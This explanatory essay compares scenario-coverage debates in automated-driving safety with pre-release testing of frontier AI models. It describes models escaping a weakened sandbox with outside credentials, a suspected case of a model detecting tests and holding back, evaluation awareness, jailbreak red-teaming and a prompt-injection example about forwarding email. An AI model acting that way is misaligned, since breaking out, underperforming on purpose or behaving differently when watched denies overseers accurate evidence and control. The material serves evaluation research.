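# What the debate over driving scenario coverage teaches about evaluating general-purpose AI

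## How driving systems and general-purpose AI models are tested for safety

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated conditions, as in a robotaxi. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is released for many tasks that its developer does not fix in advance. Before either is released, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough, and much of the evidence comes from testing.

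Driving engineers have argued for about a decade over testing a car by running it through a collection of traffic situations, called a scenario catalogue. Some doubt that passing the whole catalogue shows that a car is safe, because nobody can list every dangerous situation and the rare ones may add up to a large part of the risk. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time) run large collections of test prompts and staged tasks before a release, and the same doubt applies to these tests.

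### From test miles to scenarios

The simplest way to find out whether an automated car is safe is to drive it a very long way and count the crashes. Because crashes are rare, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh et al., 2025) estimates that this would take on the order of billions of kilometres. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) gives a range of millions or billions of miles, and adds that the industry has largely resisted "driving to safety" because of the cost and the risk. The results can also become outdated, because the usual statistical models assume a constant failure rate per mile and a software update can change that rate.

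So engineers began to stage difficult driving situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Zhao and colleagues use "scenario" to mean the development over time of a sequence of scenes, where each scene is a snapshot of the road, the road users and the relations between them. Testers pick scenarios that can occur where the car will drive and that are hard enough to make it fail, then run them in a simulator, on a proving ground or on a public road. De Gelder and colleagues describe an assurance procedure that the European SUNRISE project has built around such scenarios. The steps are to write the scenarios, assign them to a test environment, run and score them, make a decision about the system, and monitor the cars in service.

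Miles on the road amount to a random sample of the traffic a car normally meets, so the failure rate over those miles estimates the failure rate in service. Staged tests use a catalogue of deliberately chosen hard cases, and the failure rate on the catalogue estimates the rate in service only if the testers also know how often each case occurs on the road. Software engineers call sampling from normal use operational testing and choosing cases on purpose directed testing. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has formally proved that directed testing finds more faults than operational testing, and that it may do worse under conditions that are not especially unusual.

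### One manoeuvre at three levels

Engineers commonly write scenarios at three levels of detail. One example of a scenario is a cut-in, where a car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the automated vehicle.

| Level | What it contains | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | On a motorway, a slower car from the next lane moves in ahead of the automated vehicle, which has to avoid hitting it |
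| Logical | The same situation as a set of parameters, each with a range | Automated vehicle 80 to 130 km/h; other car 60 to 120 km/h; gap at the moment of crossing the line 5 to 60 m; road friction 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Concrete | One value for every parameter | 110 km/h; 80 km/h; 25 m; 0.8 |

Zhao and colleagues list a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which sits between functional and logical and holds the verbal description in machine-readable form.

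A tester can run only the concrete scenario. In this one, the automated vehicle closes on the other car at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, and would reach it in three seconds if neither changed speed. Engineers call those three seconds the time to collision and use it as one measure of how critical a scenario is. If the system needs half a second to react, it has about 21 metres left in which to shed 8.3 m/s. That takes a steady deceleration of roughly 1.7 m/s², a light press on the brake. With an initial gap of 10 metres, the required deceleration is about 6 m/s², which is hard braking. With 5 metres it is over 40 m/s², but a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 allows a little under 8. Below a gap of about 8.6 metres, then, braking alone cannot prevent the crash.

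Most of the benefit of physical parameterisation (describing test situations by measurable quantities) comes from calculations like this one. The tester knows roughly where in the ranges the hard cases lie before running any of them, and can expect a run at 25 metres to be informative about one at 26 metres.

A scenario also has to be complete, meaning that its description includes every detail that matters. Which details matter depends on the system. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of the colour of the vehicle in front, which testers can leave out unless the car's response depends on it.

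### The operational design domain, the standards and the safety case

Every scenario catalogue is specific to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers designed the system to function, such as certain roads, weather, hours and speeds. If a robotaxi's domain is the mapped streets of one city, below 80 km/h and without snow, testers need only the scenarios that can occur there.

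Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, of the University of Miami's law school, think this definition leaves out something important. They point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety engineering has often relied on a human to keep the machine inside its limits, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. A car without a driver has to do that for itself. It should refuse a trip that leads outside the domain, and it needs an acceptably safe response when something forces it out of the domain at short notice. Robotaxis haven't always had one. Koopman and Widen cite a mass stranding that reportedly happened because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the cellular network.

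Several published standards cover different parts of driving safety. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, where a component fails or software departs from its intended design. ISO 21448 covers harm a car can do while working as built, because its specification has a gap or its sensors and software have limits. It sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to shrink the area that is both unknown and hazardous. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation and groups risks by part of the driving task (perception, planning and control). UL 4600 covers the autonomous vehicle as a whole and bases its definition of "safe" on a safety case.

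A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Test results are part of the evidence, and the argument has to explain why they are enough. Under UL 4600, the people who write the case also define what "safe" means in it, though the standard strongly recommends that they add up the risk of the whole vehicle. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry has usually assessed hazards one at a time and called the car safe once no hazard posed an unreasonable risk on its own.

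### What a frontier model goes through before release

For frontier models, the closest equivalent to these standards is company policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, starting in September 2023, and California law now requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the company has to add protections. The companies derive the thresholds from threat models, which describe plausible routes by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Like the car industry, the companies address safety hazard by hazard, but here the hazard is a model's competence, whereas driving too well is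 not a safety concern for robotaxis.

Developers publish the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is a typical example. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which covers a newer model, has similar contents but puts the threshold assessment near the start rather than near the end.

OpenAI uses capability tests to determine which protections it must have in place. Its policy has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a qualitatively new route. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security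 flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This finding led OpenAI to add safeguards even for use inside the company, including encrypting the stored model and monitoring everything it does with tools.

Most of the tests are scored tasks. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the newer card, lists the ones for self-improvement. The model has to find out from code and logs why a research experiment failed, write a small program that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, and cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy. It also has to improve an already trained model on a fixed budget and compete on data from machine-learning competitions. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a judgement that no single score settles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude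 Mythos 5.1 puts that model below the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a judgement Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty".

Behaviour tests measure how a model responds to requests that are or might be harmful. OpenAI bases its test conversations on difficult cases from real use, picks ones that earlier models handled badly, and reports the share of responses that stay within its policies. It also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. It runs these tests without the product's surrounding filters to measure the model's own behaviour. This is directed testing, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The same caveat applies to a catalogue of hard driving scenarios.

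There is also no obvious pass mark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in agent settings, without the finished product's extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards in place.

Red-teaming is attacking a model on purpose to find out what makes it misbehave, and software now does much of it. OpenAI has an attacker model, GPT-Red, that writes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it has learned to refuse). Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed test set come from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, to check that Astra has learned more than the particular attacks it trained on. A harder version lets the attacker read each answer and change its approach over several turns. OpenAI reports results for this version by the number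 of attempts the attacker gets, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Measuring success over all the attempts gives a very different result from measuring it per attempt. If each attempt independently had the same chance p of getting unsafe help, the model would withstand n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% chance per attempt would leave it a 37% chance of withstanding a hundred.

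The card has separate figures for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page. The defence's average success rate against these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra.

Agent tests give the model tools and score its actions as well as its final answer. One test in the Astra card adds a honeypot, a tempting opening that the model should leave alone, to difficult hacking exercises. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). A model could solve most of these scenarios only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for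 the earlier Mythos 5.

The closest thing to test miles in OpenAI's card is a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks come from ordinary work, so the simulation is much closer to a sample of normal use than the jailbreak tests are, although the users are all OpenAI staff.

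Outside testers do the last part of the testing. For Astra they included Gray Swan, a company that specialises in automated attacks; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; and Apollo Research. Outside testers don't always agree with the developer or with each other. On GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, Mowshowitz reports that scores on OpenAI's own tests for the High threshold fell slightly, while the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found some gains and some losses.

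His best guess is that the model detected the tests and held back. That is one reader's inference, but evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) does complicate testing. OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has seen the same trend in its newest models and, Help Net Security reports, concedes that it makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Engineers testing a car can normally assume that it doesn't behave differently because it is on a proving ground.

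### What the comparison turns on

The cut-in works as a test case because a handful of measurable quantities describe it. An equivalent for an AI agent is easy to write at the functional level. A user asks the agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward all the others to a stranger. The difficulty arises at the logical level. A tester can vary the length of the message or the position of the instruction in it, but the outcome may depend on the wording, which has no numerical scale. No phrasing lies halfway between two others the way 25 metres lies halfway between 20 and 30, and no calculation like the one for braking shows where the agent stops refusing and starts complying.

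The operational design domain has a similar problem, because what makes a model general-purpose is that nobody has listed the conditions it should operate in. The closest current practice is to give different users different access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

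The driving debate developed among people who could take measurable quantities for granted. Some of its arguments probably don't need them, because driving was never as neatly measurable as the cut-in scenario suggests. Koopman and Widen describe one robotaxi that drove into wet concrete on a construction site, and another that followed an articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its back half and hit it. Varying speeds and gaps in a catalogue of ordinary cars would not have revealed the second failure. Conversely, some of what matters about an AI model can be counted, such as an attacker's attempts, tasks completed and actions flagged.

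People in this debate want different things from testing. Koopman and Widen argue that definitions of safety based on specifically identified hazards and a supervising human don't fit a machine that operates alone in an open world. ISO 21448 takes a more optimistic approach, at least on their reading, in which repeated rounds of testing and analysis are expected to make the specification complete enough before release that no unreasonable risk remains. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who works on AI, has proposed giving AI models something like an operational design domain, so that they can be assessed against a defined use. Evaluation teams at the laboratories and at institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, mostly make narrower claims about whether a model has reached a given threshold or behaves better than its predecessor. Six days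 after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the card to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

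## What coverage means with and without physical parameters

Coverage is the share of a defined space of situations that has been tested. To calculate it, a tester must define the space, divide it into parts, and decide when a part counts as tested. Changing any of these choices can change the percentage, even if nobody runs another test.

A test of the cut-in can vary the automated vehicle's speed from 80 to 130 km/h, the gap from 5 to 60 metres, and the other car's lateral speed (how fast it moves sideways into the lane) from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second. Splitting each range into ten equal bins gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, or cells. If one run is enough to cover a cell, and the runs so far have landed in 600 different cells, coverage is 60%. Choosing runs at random is inefficient because many land in cells already covered. On average, 1,000 random runs would hit about 632 cells,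 and hitting every cell would take about 7,500 runs.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of cells. Adding the other car's speed and the road friction, with ten bins each, gives 100,000 cells, and ten parameters give ten billion. Wider bins reduce the count, but one bin may then hold both safe and dangerous situations. At the earlier speeds of 110 and 80 km/h, braking alone prevents a crash only if the gap is more than about 8.6 metres. The lowest gap bin runs from 5 to 10.5 metres. A run at 10 metres passes and the cell counts as tested, even though a run at 7 metres would crash.

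Nobody has fixed where the bins should begin and end. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), current safety guidelines require a well-defined coverage of the operating conditions but leave the boundaries to narrower standards or expert judgement. Some scores called coverage don't count how many parts of the operating conditions are covered. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates scenario generators on six qualities, such as road types and the presence of pedestrians, and averages the ratings into an "ODD Coverage Score". The lowest possible rating is 0.10, so a generator with the lowest rating on every quality still scores 10 out of 100.

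### Coverage of recorded traffic

Many driving catalogues start from recordings of real traffic, so the tests miss whatever the recordings miss. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) therefore measures whether the collected scenarios contain every relevant feature of the operational design domain, and whether they account for everything that happened in the recordings.

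They adopt two requirements from earlier work on robots: a coverage measure should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven has no upper limit, so it fails. The number of failures found also fails, because nobody knows the total. Counting concrete scenarios doesn't work either, as there are virtually infinitely many. So they count pairs, each made of a scenario category (such as "cut-in") and a tag (such as "truck" or "vehicle at the rear left"). If N is the number of recorded scenarios for a pair, and the tester wants at least n of each, then

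coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The minimum stops a very common pair from making up for a missing one.

They tried this on highD, drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. Ten categories and 18 tags gave 180 pairs. The recordings contained 102,308 cases of following a car at steady speed, but only 2,992 cut-ins and 819 merges into an occupied lane. Coverage was 100% for n = 10 but lower for n = 100, partly because only 12 of the lane changes in front of a following vehicle also had another vehicle nearby moving to the right, so that pair contributed 12 out of a possible 100.

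Another metric is the share of recorded moments that fall inside at least one scenario, which came to about 75%. In the other moments, no vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions or there was no other vehicle. An eleventh category, "no vehicle ahead", would bring the figure to 100%. The remaining metrics measure whether each vehicle near the car plays a main part in some scenario, and for what share of the time it is nearby. Those reached 100% only for vehicles directly ahead and within 10 metres.

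De Gelder and colleagues caution against reading too much into a full coverage score. Two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would cover every moment of any recording but capture almost nothing about the traffic. The score also rises when software detects scenarios that did not occur. The paper distinguishes coverage from completeness, which is whether anything is missing from the data. A recording can score 100% even if the camera lost track of a vehicle.

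### A probability for every cell

These counts weight common and very rare cells equally. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, thinks this is a mistake for any system that has learned from examples. Such a system will always make some errors, so the useful measure is how often it makes them where people will use it.

He gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both testers covered both categories fully. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the true accuracy there is 90.7%. In general, if p is the probability of a cell and f is the failure rate inside it, the failure rate in use is the sum of p × f over all cells.

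Wiesbrock attaches a probability to every cell of the operational design domain. His example is automatic trains, with tracks, signals, weather and people near the line. Assigning a probability to each combination by hand would be impractical, so the modeller states how often each property occurs on its own and how some properties depend on others (skiers are unlikely in hot, dry regions, for example). Algorithms then compute the probability of each combination.

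Wiesbrock also has a rule for when to stop dividing, which he calls the uniformity hypothesis. The modeller should keep splitting until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same for all situations in a cell. The gap bin from 5 to 10.5 metres breaks that rule. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone can follow it systematically with realistic resources. He recommends making the cells as fine as possible, because he considers any approximation of the real distribution better than none.

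When testers draw cases at random from such a model, the number of runs they need depends on the failure rate and the precision they want, not on the number of cells. By Wiesbrock's formula, estimating a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within half that value, at 95% confidence, takes about 15,400 runs. Testers can also reuse older results by sorting existing runs into the model's cells and reweighting them.

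The drawback is that an average can hide a high failure rate in one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system may miss at most one person in 100 million on the track. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million, so it roughly meets the target on average. Wiesbrock proposes requiring the system to meet the target for each group separately, so someone has to decide in advance which groups matter.

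### What the parameters buy, and what they leave out

With physical parameters, a driving tester can measure how far an untested situation lies from the nearest test. The tester can also interpolate between neighbouring tests. If the car copes with a gap of 25 metres and one of 27, it very probably copes with 26. Because the braking a car needs falls steadily as the gap grows, the tester can also find the gap at which the system starts to fail by repeatedly halving the range. Seven runs locate it to within half a metre anywhere between 5 and 60 metres.

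The last is a probability for each cell, estimated from traffic recordings. The highD data contain 2,992 cut-ins, an average of about three for each of the 1,000 cells, but real cut-ins cluster, so many cells would be empty. Engineers can fill them by fitting a smooth curve through the observed values. This works only because neighbouring values occur about equally often, so estimating the probabilities requires a way to measure the distance between values.

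Interpolation is safest for the physics of braking. It is less safe for the decision to brake, which software makes, because a neural network that recognises a car from one angle may miss it from a slightly different one. So even in driving, the three properties hold less firmly for the system than for the road.

They also hold only within the modelled space. Testing all 1,000 cells shows nothing about a cut-in by a car with a trailer, or by a motorcycle against a low sun, because no cell represents either. Much of the driving dispute concerns such cases, like the robotaxi that lost track of the back half of an articulated bus. Adding parameters helps but soon makes full coverage infeasible. De Gelder and colleagues note that a method that measures coverage by parameter values has to limit the number of parameters for this reason.

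Some driving engineers have started to work with named conditions instead of physical parameters. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) defines "risk slices", which are subsets of camera images that share a condition such as night, glare or a pedestrian half hidden by a vehicle. A language model suggests candidate slices, and an engineer chooses among them. In a trial on 1,000 images, only two showed night scenes. Hüger dropped a slice for pedestrians at crossings because simple image measurements could not reliably identify them. He recommends publishing the overall result with a list of the slices for which the evidence is thin. Engineers who use named conditions can't measure the distance between cases or interpolate between them, and people who test language models have the same limitation.

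### Why text has no such scale

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 200 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁹⁰⁰ made sense, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ left, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The gap between two cars can take infinitely many values, but ten or twenty bins cover them reasonably well because the values in a narrow bin lead to similar outcomes. Text is harder to group this way because a small change in wording can change the request. "Forward Anna's messages to the accountant" and "Forward the accountant's messages to Anna" use the same words and ask for different things. A Finnish translation of the first shares almost no words with it but asks for the same thing.

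Rewording a request can also change a model's behaviour, even when the meaning stays the same. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that takes harmful requests from a public benchmark and generates variations that should draw the same response. In one of its examples, a model did not refuse consistently across the variations. A tester who saw the model refuse the original request would have been wrong to count the variations as covered.

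A single prompt isn't fully tested after one run either, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled three answers per prompt with the randomness turned down, which is common practice, and found no failures on a large majority of the prompts for several models. But a prompt that fails one time in twenty has an 86% chance of showing no failure in three samples. So for a language model, the rule for when a part counts as tested also needs to include a number of repetitions.

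Evaluators have four main substitutes for physical parameters, and none of them recovers all three properties.

| Substitute | Distance | Interpolation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomies of topics or harms | No | No | Only if someone counts how often each topic comes up in use |
| Distances between learned representations | Yes | Unreliable | Yes, by placing real queries in the same space |
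| Combinations of attributes | Crude: the number of attributes that differ | Only if the attributes act separately | For ordinary attributes, but not for attackers' choices |
| Samples of real traffic | No | No | Yes, for the uses in the sample |

### Taxonomies of topics and harms

The simplest way to divide the space is to write a list of categories and sort the test questions into them. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bench-2-CoP* with 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks. Their categories were the 13 capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do) listed in the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. A language model sorted the questions. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had labelled, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

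The questions were spread very unevenly across capabilities and propensities. In an average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions covered the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to state false things as fact. There were 31 questions on offensive cyber skills and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. No questions covered a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. None covered its propensity for collusion or conflict with other AI systems.

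Measured coverage depends on how many questions a category needs to count as covered. If one is enough, the six benchmarks cover 17 of the 22 categories, or 77%. Coverage falls to 55% if a category needs 100 questions and to 27% if it needs 1,000. The labels can also be misleading. The capability with the most questions was handling several kinds of media, with 9,502, but most of these only describe a picture or diagram in words.

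The zeros apply only to those six benchmarks, most of which test knowledge and reasoning. Developers also run other tests before a release, and OpenAI's tests for self-improvement, for example, fall in one of the empty categories. The public material has also grown. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) draws 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and groups them under the code's four systemic risks, one of which is loss of control. Its team chose the benchmarks it judged to give the clearest evidence for each risk, and did not try to estimate how much of each risk the items leave out.

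A taxonomy is good for finding categories that no benchmark question covers. But it doesn't define a distance between categories, so cyber skills are no nearer to autonomy than to persuasion. Even within a category, a correct answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. The percentage of questions in each category also reflects what benchmark writers chose to write about. Estimating the probability that a real conversation falls in each category would require sorting real conversations into the same categories.

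### Distances between learned representations

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Evaluators can use embeddings to measure how close their test prompts are to each other and to real use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measured the similarity of safety benchmark prompts to each other (0.18 to 0.19) and to 9,089 real user queries (0.055 to 0.057). By this measure, the test prompts are about three times as similar to each other as to ordinary use. Some of that gap is deliberate, because a test of harmful requests shouldn't look like everyday use, but it does mean that the benchmark covers a small and unusual region.

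Another approach takes the distances and divisions from inside the model. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and recorded which concepts became active. Together the benchmarks missed only 314 concepts, about 1%, but nine of the ten each missed at least 30%.

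Bohacek and colleagues found fairly specific gaps, including regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining why it needs more information. Discussion of English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts. The 99% figure is generous because a concept counts as missing only if its average activation is almost nil. A model can activate the concept of refusing politely while reading a question that never tests whether it refuses. They also point out that the method can't find gaps in concepts the model doesn't represent, and those may be some of the most important gaps for safety.

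Software testers use a related measure, neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests have activated. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) found that adversarial prompts increase neuron coverage significantly more than harmless ones do. An increase may therefore indicate that a test set contains something unusual, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in use. Wiesbrock makes this criticism of such measures in general.

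A test set could also look thorough in one space and patchy in another. *Less is Enough* (2026) argues that covering the clusters of an ordinary embedding is only a proxy for covering the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Good coverage in either space doesn't guarantee that test results hold for untested prompts nearby. Two wordings of a harmful request should lie very close together in a space that tracks meaning, yet the model may refuse one and answer the other.

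### Combinations of attributes

Describing each prompt by several attributes and crossing them gives the closest equivalent to the grid of 1,000 cut-in cells. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, has 1,993 prompts that span nine risk categories, ten attack strategies and two languages. Crossing the three gives 180 cells, or about 11 prompts per cell if they were evenly spread. Covering every pair of attribute values at least once, which software engineers call combinatorial testing, could take as few as 90 prompts. Wiesbrock's objection applies, because the result contains equal numbers of common and rare cases.

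*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on language models into a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals (harmful output, control of the model's tools, private information, or a disrupted service), and the six columns are types of technique. Three major benchmarks together fill at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench accounts for four of them, two only partly, all in the row for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test prompt injection and fill the same two cells. None of the three tests attacks that disrupt a service.

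Even the filled cells are large. Iyer and colleagues count disguised wording that gets round safety training as a covered cell, but it contains 125 of the 507 attack types in their catalogue, while HarmBench has 18 attack methods in total. This cell is far too coarse by the standard of the uniformity hypothesis.

A grid of attributes, such as language, topic and technique, provides some of the structure that physical parameters do. Two prompts that differ only in language are closer than two that differ in all three attributes, although there is no measure of how differently English and Swahili affect refusals. Testers can also interpolate if the attributes act separately. If a model resists a technique in English and handles Swahili well in general, a tester might infer that it resists the technique in Swahili. That is a guess, and an attacker would try that combination. Testers can estimate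 probabilities for attributes that ordinary users choose, such as language, but probabilities mean little for attack techniques, because an attacker who learns that a combination works will use it more.

### Samples of real traffic

The last substitute draws test inputs from what people actually send instead of dividing up the space. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model works this way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues say in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that this approach turns coverage largely into a matter of simulating enough conversations and having good enough ways to spot the bad answers in them. The approach resembles Wiesbrock's sampling from a model of the operational domain, but it doesn't require anyone to build a model of the domain.

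It recovers only the probability, and only for the traffic in the sample. The main experiments used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all API and coding agent traffic. Any such sample, however large, misses people who plan to use the new model for a purpose that no current user has.

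## Whether a list of test cases can ever be sufficient

Even complete coverage of a list is no evidence about situations that the list leaves out. To conclude that a system is safe because it passed every test on a list, a developer needs four claims to be true:

1. The list contains every reasonably foreseeable dangerous situation.
2. The tests represent each situation on the list.
3. A system that passes a test will also behave well when it meets that situation in use.
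4. Dangerous situations missing from the list are rare enough, or mild enough, to accept.

If all four claims hold, the conclusion follows, because every dangerous situation is either on the list and handled or off the list and tolerable. But making the first claim easier to support tends to make the last one harder to support. A narrow definition of "reasonably foreseeable" makes the list easier to finish but leaves more danger outside it.

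### What a careful driver could foresee and prevent

The best defence of a driving catalogue is that it only has to contain what people would expect a good human driver to cope with. Under UN Regulation 157 (2021), a system that takes over the driving for part of a trip "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Similarly, in the ISO 34502 framework, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), developers identify reasonably foreseeable risk factors and build the catalogue from them. One suggested test objective is that the car prevents any accident that a model of a "competent and careful human driver" would have prevented.

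This gives the list an end, and it seems fair, since few people blame a driver for a crash that no careful driver could have avoided. But an engineer can't test against "reasonably foreseeable" without a number. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, call a situation foreseeable if drivers meet it more often than some chosen number of times per hour. Their data, 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers on a fixed route, contained 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. From these they estimated a range of cut-ins wide enough that drivers meet one outside it only once in 10 hours, and a wider range for once in 100 hours.

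They did this in two ways. One method fits a smooth distribution to all the cut-ins. The other uses only the tenth in which the other car was slowest relative to the test vehicle. For an automated vehicle travelling at 110 km/h, the results come out like this:

| Drivers meet a cut-in outside the range | Shortest foreseeable gap | Slowest foreseeable car, all cut-ins | Slowest foreseeable car, slowest tenth |
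|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.1 m | 77 km/h | 89 km/h |
| Once in 100 hours | 0.9 m | 11 km/h | 46 km/h |

A car pulling out at 20 km/h can therefore count as foreseeable or unforeseeable on the same 63 hours of data. De Gelder and Op den Camp compared their results with another group's and say they can't objectively call either better. They also estimate that a threshold of once in 100 hours needs roughly 100 hours of data, which is more than they had. Even that threshold is probably too lax for a large fleet, since a thousand robotaxis each driving ten hours a day would meet a once-in-100-hours situation about 100 times a day.

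Calling a crash preventable requires a model of a careful driver. The model driver used here reacts after 0.92 seconds on average and brakes at no more than 6 m/s². It crashed in about 2 of every 1,000 simulated cut-ins. At 4.7 cut-ins an hour, that is about one crash every 100 hours, far more often than real people crash. Either the model driver is less capable than real drivers or the estimated distribution contains too many extreme cut-ins.

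In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested the two driver models in the UN regulation on 38 real cut-ins that nearly ended in a crash. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. The other braked much earlier than the humans and seemed overly careful. A regulator using the late-braking model could excuse a car for crashes that ordinary drivers avoid.

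Better data also wouldn't settle whether a situation was foreseeable, because that depends on how someone describes it. Koopman and Widen discuss a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person underneath. The company tried to present this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. It was a freak event if the description includes the other vehicle and the throw. But it's foreseeable that a car may have a person underneath it after hitting someone, and Koopman and Widen object that the car should not have moved until the pedestrian had been located.

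That suggests writing the list in broad terms. DGITM, a French government transport directorate, recommends this in *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), and sees value in very general rules from the highway code, such as not surprising other road users. In September 2024 it held a seminar to think up scenarios, and the participants' lists went beyond those that regulators and research projects had already produced. This is decent evidence that the earlier lists were incomplete, and the new ones probably are too.

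### From a description to a test, and from a test to the road

A broad scenario description covers more situations, but testers can run only concrete cases, so a few cases have to represent many. DGITM proposes that the regulator list families of scenarios and the manufacturer find the most severe versions of each, which it calls the "severity envelope". If the car copes with the most severe cut-in by another vehicle, it should cope with all the milder ones.

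This is sound for braking, since a gap of 10 metres is always harder than one of 25. It is much less convincing for recognising objects, because the cases that are hard for a neural network may not look severe. Koopman and Widen suggest that if the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, a car may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic. This could happen at low speed in good light. ISO deliberately leaves such weaknesses out of scenario-based analysis, which considers general physical limits, such as what a sensor can see from its position. The limits of a particular machine-learning classifier belong to a separate analysis of the system. One catalogue can therefore serve many different cars, but no catalogue of this kind contains the situations that are difficult only for the car under test.

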